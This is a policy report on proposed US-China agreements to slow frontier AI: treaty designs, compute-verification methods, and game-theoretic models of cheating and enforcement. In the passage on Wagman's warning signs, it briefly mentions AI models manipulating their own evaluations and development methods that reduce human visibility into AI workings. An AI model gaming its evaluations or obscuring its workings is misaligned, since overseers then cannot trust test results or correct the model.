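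Other countries would have to accept rules that two powers control. Scher and colleagues expect most to join once they understand the risks, and suggest rewarding them with security and access to AI infrastructure. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. The draft is therefore much harsher on outsiders than the Montreal Protocol was. Members would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and could impose sanctions on a country trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could launch cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

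MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful force. But Chapter VII gives the power to authorise force to the Security Council, and a treaty cannot bind a country that has not consented to it. Two governments that bombed a data centre in a country outside their treaty would therefore need a legal justification other than the treaty itself. The threat might still deter a small country, but it would be much less believable against a nuclear-armed one.

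Scher and colleagues admit that under their plan the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that a government could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea".

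### Which demands the draft would let people refuse

The draft would help most against a demand for a bigger model. An investor who threatens to fund a rival has less leverage if the rival faces the same ban. A general who warns that China is about to pull ahead would have to explain how it could do so while American inspectors were at its data centres. If the general suspected a secret project, the minister could request a short-notice inspection, which the draft allows. Members would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving.

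A customer could still ask a firm to remove a safeguard from a model it had trained before the treaty, and a defence ministry could still insist on "any lawful use" of such a model. These demands might become more common, since firms that could no longer compete by training larger models would compete harder on price and on what they let customers do.

Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards a treaty would also have to control how people run it. They say the same applies to AI that can do much of the work of AI development. Wagman recounts that by September 2026 Dario Amodei was citing the acceleration of AI-assisted AI development in his public call for "pacing the frontier". A treaty negotiated now might already need more intrusive controls than a draft written in 2025.

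### Lighter proposals

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty in 2025 that would let developers exceed a computation threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the developer is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

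This would be much less burdensome than a halt if most models turned out to be safe, but it would depend on tests that are not yet good enough. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a test's wording can alter the results. They also describe an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove it is dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well might still be no help to a novice trying to make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide affirmative evidence that a model is safe.

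Under the conditional treaty, a chief executive could tell investors that the institutes had ordered a pause and that the company could not override it. The pressure would then fall on the institutes, and an impatient government could demand a favourable reading of an ambiguous test result. The arrangement would withstand that pressure better if foreign institutes shared the decision, but officials would first have to give the institutes the authority that, according to Asia Society, they often lack. Until the institutes objected, firms would still have strong reasons to hurry.

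Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, suggests that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must slow or pause when one appears. This would avoid a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. Wagman reasons that although the two countries disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI, neither would gain from losing control of its own systems. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, a sharp increase in biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual growth in chip use. Another would be a development method that greatly reduced how much humans could see of an AI's workings.

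The brakes would be easier to accept than a ban because nobody would give anything up until a warning sign appeared. But that is also when governments would be most tempted to break their promise. If AI began to speed up research, for example, a government would have a more urgent reason for restraint but might also think the prize was close. Officials who wanted to continue could argue that the sign had not really appeared. "Rapid growth" is vague enough to allow that argument, so negotiators would have to replace it with a number and agree on who measures it. They would then face much of the difficulty that Wagman hoped to avoid.

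Martin and Kelly think outsiders could check compliance with limits on deployment as well as development. Limits on deployment could cover demands that the MIRI draft does not address, such as a customer's request to remove a safeguard. How much they would help against such demands from a defence ministry would depend on whether governments agreed to cover military users, whom the Council of Europe's treaty leaves out.

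| Proposal | A demand it could help refuse | A demand it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Train a larger model before a rival does | Remove safeguards from an existing model |
| Conditional treaty | Continue after the institutes have ordered a pause | Hurry before they object |
| Martin and Kelly's model | Skip an audited constraint on development or deployment | Anything that the negotiators exempt |
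| Wagman's brakes | Keep going after an agreed warning sign | Race while no warning has appeared |

### Would such limits be worth having?

People's views on a halt will depend on how dangerous they think AI is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments act on risks hundreds of times less likely in fields such as nuclear power. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand may reasonably object to losing decades of medical and economic progress, and might prefer Wagman's brakes, under which little would be lost if no warning ever appeared.

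Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement that allows for a long halt because leaders could always end it early. A short pause could be enough if AI is soon able to do much of the research on making AI safe. They reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems capable enough to solve it may themselves be unsafe. They concede that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk.

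A third objection is that a government that knows where every large cluster is and monitors leading researchers could use those powers for repression. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, since between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This comparison assumes that somebody will build superintelligence and keep control of it. A reader who doubts that it is coming soon would see the repression as a certain harm and the benefit as speculative. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and control shared between countries as safeguards, but shared control would do little to protect a dissident if both governments in charge want the same information.

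The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects to arms control on AI for different reasons. It argues that China favours such agreements because American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies did not, and because China is behind. The first argument is a serious objection to a treaty that leaves each country to police itself, as the anti-bribery treaty does. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which would put American inspectors in Chinese facilities and let US intelligence agencies carry out their own checks, though it is unclear whether those checks would work. The second argument could count in favour of a treaty. If China is behind and would like a limit, it may be easier to persuade than the weaker state in Roussel and colleagues' model, though it would be tempted to break the limit once it saw a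 chance to overtake.

The value of the US lead in AI is disputed. The Trump administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", while Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition with China is not really a race and would not be worth running even if it were. If they are right, giving up the US lead, one of the main drawbacks of the MIRI draft, would matter little. Part of the case for a treaty would also disappear, because a government that did not fear losing could resist competitive pressure without one.

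### Is there any prospect of agreement?

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. They still said so in the abstract when the paper was published in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher and colleagues, 2026). The US government has gone no further than talks with China, and Trump rejected global AI regulation in November.

Public opinion is more favourable. An Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026, quoted by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right, and 8 percent thought it too slow. The question did not mention a treaty, Chinese inspectors or the loss of an American lead, and support for a slowdown would probably fall once opponents raised them. The legal scholars Koh and Walton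 (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that the warnings from the industry's leaders require urgent international legal efforts.

MIRI replies that many policies lack political support until an accident, a near miss or a popular movement suddenly creates it. Having a text ready could then save months of drafting. But governments in a hurry may sign only what they can agree on quickly and leave inspections for later, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

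The draft's supporters suggest that governments adopt it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start to track chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and test inspection methods together before accepting any binding limit. The September agreement on an incident channel resembles part of the second stage, although the agreement the White House announced did not include advance notice of training runs.

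Going step by step makes agreement more likely, and the two governments would learn something about each other's reliability before risking much. But the early steps are voluntary, so a government under pressure during those years would have no binding limit to cite. Scher and colleagues also warn that delay makes the eventual limit harder to enforce, because chips spread to more places and inspectors need to find smaller clusters as algorithms improve.

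## Can a state check that a rival is keeping to a limit?

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping to it. A minister who holds back because a rival has promised to do the same needs evidence of what the rival is doing. Without it, the minister will struggle to answer a general who alleges cheating. For frontier AI, most proposals start with the specialised chips that train and run large models. Chips are harder to hide than algorithms, which fit on a portable drive, and they have fewer innocent uses than electricity.

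Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The rival has no undeclared clusters of chips.
- Its declared clusters have done no large undeclared jobs.
- Each declared job was what the rival said it was.
- The declared jobs complied with the rules.

If all four are true, the rival cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. But a rival that wants to cheat needs only one way to evade inspectors, and it will look for the one they are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of other violations but only 20 percent of hidden clusters, a sensible rival would hide its chips, and inspectors would catch it about 20 percent of the time, however good their other methods were.

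### How many chips a limit would catch

How hard it is to check depends heavily on where the limit is. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The table shows how many chips it would take to reach various limits in that time. It assumes that each chip costs $31,000 and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

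| Training limit (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $900 million | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $90 million | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | $9 million | 0.4 megawatts |

A 40-megawatt site needs a large grid connection, and satellites could probably find it. The 290 chips in the last row would fit in 37 servers, which a large office building could power. The MIRI draft treaty bans training above this lowest limit.

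A state could also hide a training run inside data centres that inspectors already know about. Suppose it declares a million chips, and inspectors can account for 99 percent of the chips' time. The other 1 percent could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough for 34 separate runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 290 days.

Spot checks are also less likely to catch smaller runs. Suppose the country disguises a forbidden run as permitted work, and inspectors pick chips at random and always recognise forbidden work. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a run on 29,000 of the million chips, they would need to check about 100. For a run on 290 chips, they would need to check more than 10,000.

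Better algorithms make verification harder every year. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite in the MIRI draft, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,600 next year and 360 after four years. If chips also became a third faster each year, about 110 would be enough by then. To keep blocking the same capability, governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters each time.

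For this reason, Baker and colleagues think that no agreement could prevent a given capability indefinitely. They suggest using verification to oversee the newest capabilities, so governments have time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or large experiments on algorithms, but these restrictions would be costly.

### Finding the chips

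*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a cheat may not need a single conspicuous building. The chip supply chain is also narrow, and inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory.

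Owners of chips already in use would declare them, and inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. The obvious weakness is that this would miss any chips that disappeared before the count.

Future chips could report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would reveal only a general location, so a government may find it easier to accept than a visit from inspectors. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

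### Finding out what known chips are doing

Counting the chips in a building does not show what they are computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that, without special tools, even an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is doing.

One approach resembles a financial audit. The owner keeps a log of everything its chips do, inspectors check the log, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run. To check a logged training run, inspectors could choose a random stretch of the training, repeat it from the saved copy of the model at its start, and see whether they get the next saved copy. They would have to do this on computers that both sides trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Computers also do not always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation,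 so inspectors would have to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

Inspectors could instead make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Groups that train a model together must exchange updates to it, and a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is about 2 terabytes. Running a finished model (inference) needs much less communication, since a text reply is usually a few kilobytes. Slow connections would therefore permit inference but obstruct large training runs. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but a cheat could try to compress the updates or exchange them less often.

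A third possibility is a secure processor attached to each chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips that chip may communicate with. A tamper-proof case might destroy the chip if anyone opened it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. They warned that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research.

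Finally, inspectors may want to test a model for dangerous abilities, and must then check that it is the one in use. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some recent chips, can run a program that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a powerful government.

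### Six layers

Baker and colleagues organise the available methods into six layers, three of them technical and three reliant on people. In principle, each layer could confirm all four claims by itself if states developed it fully.

| Layer | How it would work | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved software and keep signed records of their work | Some chips have early versions | Existing versions are probably hackable, and a rival may distrust the manufacturer |
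| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers are building pilots | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals to estimate how much work the chips did | Early tests | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Close to ready | A violation may need only a few loyal people |
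| Staff interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Close to ready | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several imperfect layers of verification can work well together. If three layers each have an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5 percent. The three layers that rely on people are not fully independent, because a small and loyal team could defeat all of them at once.

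Insiders are more likely to expose a secret project if it has a large team. If a project employs 500 people and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. In a country that punishes informers harshly, each person's chance might be only 0.1 percent, and a project with 500 people would then have a 61 percent chance of staying secret. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more than 500 people, yet Western governments learned its size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, they may also reduce the number of people.

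The technical layers depend less on individual courage, but Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around them. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely mostly on people.

### Turning goals into checkable claims

No instrument can check whether a country is developing AI responsibly, so negotiators would first have to turn such goals into claims that inspectors can test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers this step and describes three complementary ways to check a claim, based on oversight (such as inspections and staff interviews), proof (such as cryptographic proofs) and infrastructure (such as network taps or secure chips). The paper has American, Chinese and other authors, and was published on November 24 by the Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues on AI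 safety.

Three claims proposed by the engineering firm Amodo in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* show how specifically a claim must be worded: that certain chips are doing only inference and no training, that the model running on them has passed certain tests, and that a training run is using agreed code and data. Each leaves something out. A model that passed its tests may still be dangerous if the tests were weak, and a claim about certain chips does not cover other chips. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that a country could respect a FLOP limit without achieving the limit's purpose.

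Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. If one country designed a device alone, the other would probably be suspicious of it, even if it worked perfectly. Shih and colleagues say that some methods are more developed than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

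### What engineers had built by late 2026

Some of the technical methods now work in small tests. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, with a coil that fits around a cable. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current recorded when the chip was idle or running a finished AI model. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which the chip was training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When the chip alternated between permitted work and hidden training, the method detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

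In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this kind of classification would probably be difficult, though more feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code to get correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's method doesn't need examples of forbidden work, but it needs a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model while making that recording, the monitor could miss later training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

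The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is tolerable for one chip, but 29,000 chips with the same error rate would produce more than 3,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to investigate only alarms that lasted or appeared on many chips at once, but a cheating state would then try to keep its training brief and scattered.

A different method can prove which model wrote a particular answer. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with academic and industry collaborators. The company running the model first publishes the model's digital fingerprint. FlashProve then produces a short mathematical proof that an answer came from the model with that fingerprint, without revealing the model.

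These proofs used to take too much computation to be practical. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported that FlashProve needed about 72 times the usual chip time in a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

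Proving every answer would still be impractical if each proof took 72 times as much computing as the answer itself, but inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7 percent to the company's computing, and one in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent. The company would have to record all its answers before it learned which ones the inspectors had chosen. Even then, the proofs would cover only recorded answers, and the company could run another model on other chips without recording what it produced.

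Larger trials are under way. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, in which network taps record the data and a second computer repeats some of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. These descriptions come from the companies, and a rack is much smaller than a frontier data centre. Computing centres that two rival governments both trust are still proposals, as are chips secure enough to report accurately even if their owner tampers with them.

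The implications for a treaty signed today are disputed. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded that a pause on training would now probably require shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the centres to restart. A shutdown is comparatively easy to verify, since an idle building uses little power, but it would also stop all the ordinary services that run there, including those that support medical, commercial and scientific work.

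AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. It argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide from inspectors who work alongside staff, examine company data and question employees. That is plausible for a large run at a company that has agreed to admit inspectors, and Scher and Thiergart also think that more access can often replace missing technology. But such inspections do little to rule out a secret government site, and few governments would want a rival's inspectors working alongside their researchers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) takes a middle position, finding that existing hardware is enough to check some agreements and that rules on AI in data centres could become checkable within a few years, given serious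 effort.

### Limits on deployment

A developer can break a deployment limit without any large training run. Testing a public model through an ordinary account is an unreliable check, because a dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them a better-behaved model. Such testing would also miss a model that a government was using for cyberattacks or disinformation.

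Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In the comparison Pogorelec reported, the 400-billion-parameter Llama model ran on eight H100s, which fit in one server. No plausible system of chip inspections could find every server of that size. Baker and colleagues think that power sensors and staff reports would probably miss deployments this small, and that only secure chips or network taps might catch them.

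Controlling the model file may be more practical. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This could work for a model that a developer keeps to itself. Once a developer has published the parameters, nobody can know how many copies exist or what safeguards users have removed.

Many researchers now want to start by checking inference. If inspectors could confirm that known chips were running only approved models, governments could pause training while existing services continued. Lui (2026) supports this work in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* but warns against relying on it alone. Checking training is probably harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits.

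The boundary between training and inference is also blurry. In much modern training, a model attempts problems and then learns from the attempts that succeed. Making the attempts is inference, so a developer could do that part on monitored chips and send the results to a smaller hidden cluster for the learning.

Some rules would restrict how people use an approved model. Proof that the approved model is running can't show that these rules are being followed, because the violation lies in the request. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring system for rival states, treats such misuse as the hardest violation to detect. Inspectors would have to screen what users ask and what the model answers, which may be among a defence ministry's most closely guarded secrets.

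### Use inside a firm

A firm can gain a great deal from its best model without releasing it. Suppose it has the 29,000 chips from the earlier example and a finished model with a trillion parameters. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so at the same 40 percent efficiency the chips could produce nearly 6 million tokens a second. That is enough to run more than 100,000 copies of the model at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. Inference is usually less efficient than training, but even at a tenth of that efficiency the chips could run more than 10,000 copies. If the copies did AI research, the firm could advance quickly without starting a training run that exceeded the limit.

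From outside, a developer's internal use of a model looks much like serving customers, since the same chips do the same kind of work. Kimpson's monitor classified running a model as permitted, so it was not designed to detect internal use. An agreement to limit internal use would need a rule that explicitly covered it. The *System overview* gives the example of requiring approval for every model before use, even if the developer never releases it.

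Inspectors could then use network records to check compliance with the rule. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article by Dong on the website of China's Tsinghua University, describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Such records could show that a firm's models were spending half their time on AI research, but they would also contain the research a competitor most wanted to read. An embedded evaluator might examine them in confidence, though neither the Chinese nor the American government would have much reason to trust an evaluator from the other country.

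### When inspection is itself a threat

Governments have refused inspections even when they had nothing illegal to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but the same openness can show an enemy what to attack, steal or copy. Rivals can reach an agreement only if each can safely allow enough openness to reassure the other.

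The security a country would lose by admitting inspectors can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose, as an invented example, that a mutual limit is worth 10 to each country. Inspectors need access of at least 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be confident of catching a cheat. Full access would reduce the inspected country's security by 20, so access of 0.7 would reduce it by 14. That is more than the limit is worth, so the country refuses to sign. If a new technique cut the loss from full access to 5, the loss at 0.7 would be only 3.5, and both countries would gain by signing.

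Coe and Vaynman found that this trade-off between transparency and security had undermined arms control in three settings: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. The fear that inspectors would spy was sometimes justified. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's security services. The Washington Naval Treaty partly avoided the problem because rivals could count battleships without going aboard.

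Frontier AI seems to be a bad case for inspection. A spy who copies a model does not then have to build it, as he would after seeing a missile. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training methods are even easier to carry away. Inspectors would also learn how far ahead or behind a rival was, and in some of the race models above, that knowledge makes the leader less careful.

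The locations of data centres are sensitive too, since an enemy could attack them. Baker and colleagues think this is a smaller obstacle, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

### Can rivals check without seeing?

Modern cryptography may weaken the trade-off. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could verify compliance with a treaty by running computations that use private data but reveal only the result. For instance, an inspector might learn that a model had passed a test without seeing the model. In the invented example, this technique lowers the cost of access from 20 to 5.

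The working draft describes a monitoring system that might work between governments that trust each other very little. Network taps record everything that passes between the chips, but the records stay in the owner's building. The inspecting country receives only a fingerprint of each record. If the owner later altered a record, it would no longer match its fingerprint. The inspectors pick fingerprints at random, and the owner feeds the matching records into a sealed computer, which returns an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, such as pass or fail.

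The design does not rely on any chip that both countries must trust, because nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden sabotage. Each side would use simple devices it made itself, and guards and cameras would protect the equipment. The draft's target is to add less than 10 percent to the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. The design has not been tested in the way nuclear inspection methods have.

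If the equipment is secure, these methods answer Coe and Vaynman's objection well for declared work at a declared site, because the question is narrow, the owner knows in advance what the answer will reveal, and the most valuable secrets stay on site. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that securing the equipment well enough for highly sensitive work will take serious investment. Confidential computing already works on a limited scale for less sensitive work.

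A country can prove that a known chip did a certain calculation, but such proofs do not help with undeclared sites, because no calculation can show that the country has no other chips. Inspectors would still need access to chip factories and suspicious buildings. Some of these buildings are on military bases, where the trade-off between inspection and military secrecy is as severe as ever. A low training limit makes the problem worse, because many more buildings could hide 290 chips than could hide 29,000.

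These checks can also give ambiguous results. A fingerprint that fails to match may mean cheating, a software error or a faulty memory chip. If the owner can always blame a fault, the check deters nobody, but if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The working draft therefore calls for a procedure that reveals more information in steps until the cause is clear. An innocent country with unreliable equipment could then reveal secrets that the system was supposed to protect.

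Nuclear arms control offers some guidance on how rivals might begin. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two systems that AI researchers often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, while the parties to arms control treaties check each other's weapons under rules they negotiated. A limit between the United States and China would need something like the mutual checks in arms control treaties, while checks on other members of a treaty could resemble the Agency's. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

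Political cooperation and better verification can still support each other. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they did not ratify it for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments then agreed on stricter verification rules and brought the treaty into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test verification methods together on an old AI model that neither government minds exposing.

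## What happens when a party cheats or leaves?

Inspectors can report a violation, but no authority above the governments can punish it. The other parties to an AI treaty would have to respond themselves, and most of their options would hurt them too. A government tempted to cheat will therefore consider whether the others would actually respond. The table gives rough judgements of the main options.

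| Response | Who can use it | How soon it hurts the cheat | Cost to the punisher | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing again | A party with its own frontier programme | Weeks to months | The dangers of a renewed race | Usually, but less so the more the punisher fears the race |
| Denying chips | Countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines | Months to years | Lost sales | Yes, since the United States already does it |
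| Trade sanctions | Large trading partners | Months to years | Lost trade | More against small economies than against the United States or China |
| Sabotage or force | States with strong intelligence services or armed forces | Hours to weeks | Retaliation, possibly war | Doubtful against a nuclear power, except for covert sabotage |

### Racing again

A country can respond to cheating by dropping its own restraint. It needs no allies to do this, and a material breach of a two-party treaty legally entitles it to do so. The threat alone can keep both countries compliant if they care enough about the future and can detect cheating quickly.

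Suppose mutual restraint is worth *v* a month more to each country than a race. A country that secretly cheats gains an extra *h* a month until its rival detects this and responds, after *T* months. From then on both race, and the cheat loses *v* every month. A benefit next month counts for only *d* times as much as the same benefit now, where *d*, the discount factor, is less than 1. In today's terms:

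- Gain from cheating: *h*(1 + *d* + … + *d*ᵀ⁻¹) = *h*(1 − *d*ᵀ)/(1 − *d*)
- Loss from cheating: *v*(*d*ᵀ + *d*ᵀ⁺¹ + …) = *vd*ᵀ/(1 − *d*)

The pact holds by itself if the loss is at least as large as the gain, that is, if *vd*ᵀ ≥ *h*(1 − *d*ᵀ). This rearranges to *d*ᵀ ≥ *h*/(*h* + *v*).

If *h* = 2 and *v* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/3. With *d* = 0.95 a month, detection and response must come within 7 months, since 0.95⁷ is about 0.70 and 0.95⁸ is about 0.66. With *d* = 0.85, they must come within 2 months.

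Even a patient government can have a low *d* if it thinks the contest will soon be over, after which the pact would be worthless. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that somebody wins for good, *d* is 0.95 and the average wait is 20 months. At 15 percent, *d* is 0.85 and the average wait is less than 7 months. So a belief that AI progress is about to accelerate makes a pact harder to keep, even if it also makes the pact more valuable.

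At the pace of late 2026, these deadlines are tight. Seven months is about the gap between American and Chinese models, and long enough for two training runs of 100 days. A two-month deadline would require inspectors to catch a 100-day run before it finished, and their government to decide how to respond within the same two months.

Other assumptions move the deadline a lot. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

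| Change | Deadline if *d* = 0.95 | Deadline if *d* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 2 months |
| Other penalties cost the cheat a further 1 a month | 13 months | 4 months |
| The countries return to restraint after a year of racing | 4 months | 2 months |
| The cheat keeps a lead worth 0.5 a month | 4 months | 1 month |
| The cheat keeps a lead worth 1 a month | None is short enough | None is short enough |

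A country that is considering cheating may not believe the other's threat to race forever, because both would be better off returning to restraint. A lasting lead from cheating is a worse problem, because the threat won't deter cheating if the lead is worth as much as the cooperation the cheater would lose.

Whether AI could produce such a lead is disputed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to a nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *π* the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. With *I* = 10, *D* = 100 and *π* = 0.5, the prize must exceed 120, or only 20 if there is no retaliation. The paper argues that a country that controlled AGI would dominate its rival so completely that it need not fear retaliation.

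James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that AGI will not give a country a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one, partly because nobody could test either in realistic conditions. If he is right, such a power could lose an AI race and still be protected from invasion by its nuclear weapons. Those weapons would be less help in enforcing a treaty, since hardly anyone would believe a threat of nuclear war over an illegal training run.

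### A shrinking time to respond

The time a cheater needs to catch up can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, because the leader is no longer making advances it can copy. But Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats after two years of compliance would need only 5.7 months.

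As the time available to respond to cheating shrinks, a pact needs more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the pact is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pact to 31.8 months, but if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the pact lasts only 10.9. These dates depend on invented national payoffs, but the trend suggests that any pause that lets data centres keep growing could become harder to sustain over time.

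The example also shows that inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. At the start, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter the follower, because it would gain only slightly more by cheating than by complying. Those odds would not reassure a government that considers a successful breakout intolerable, since a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

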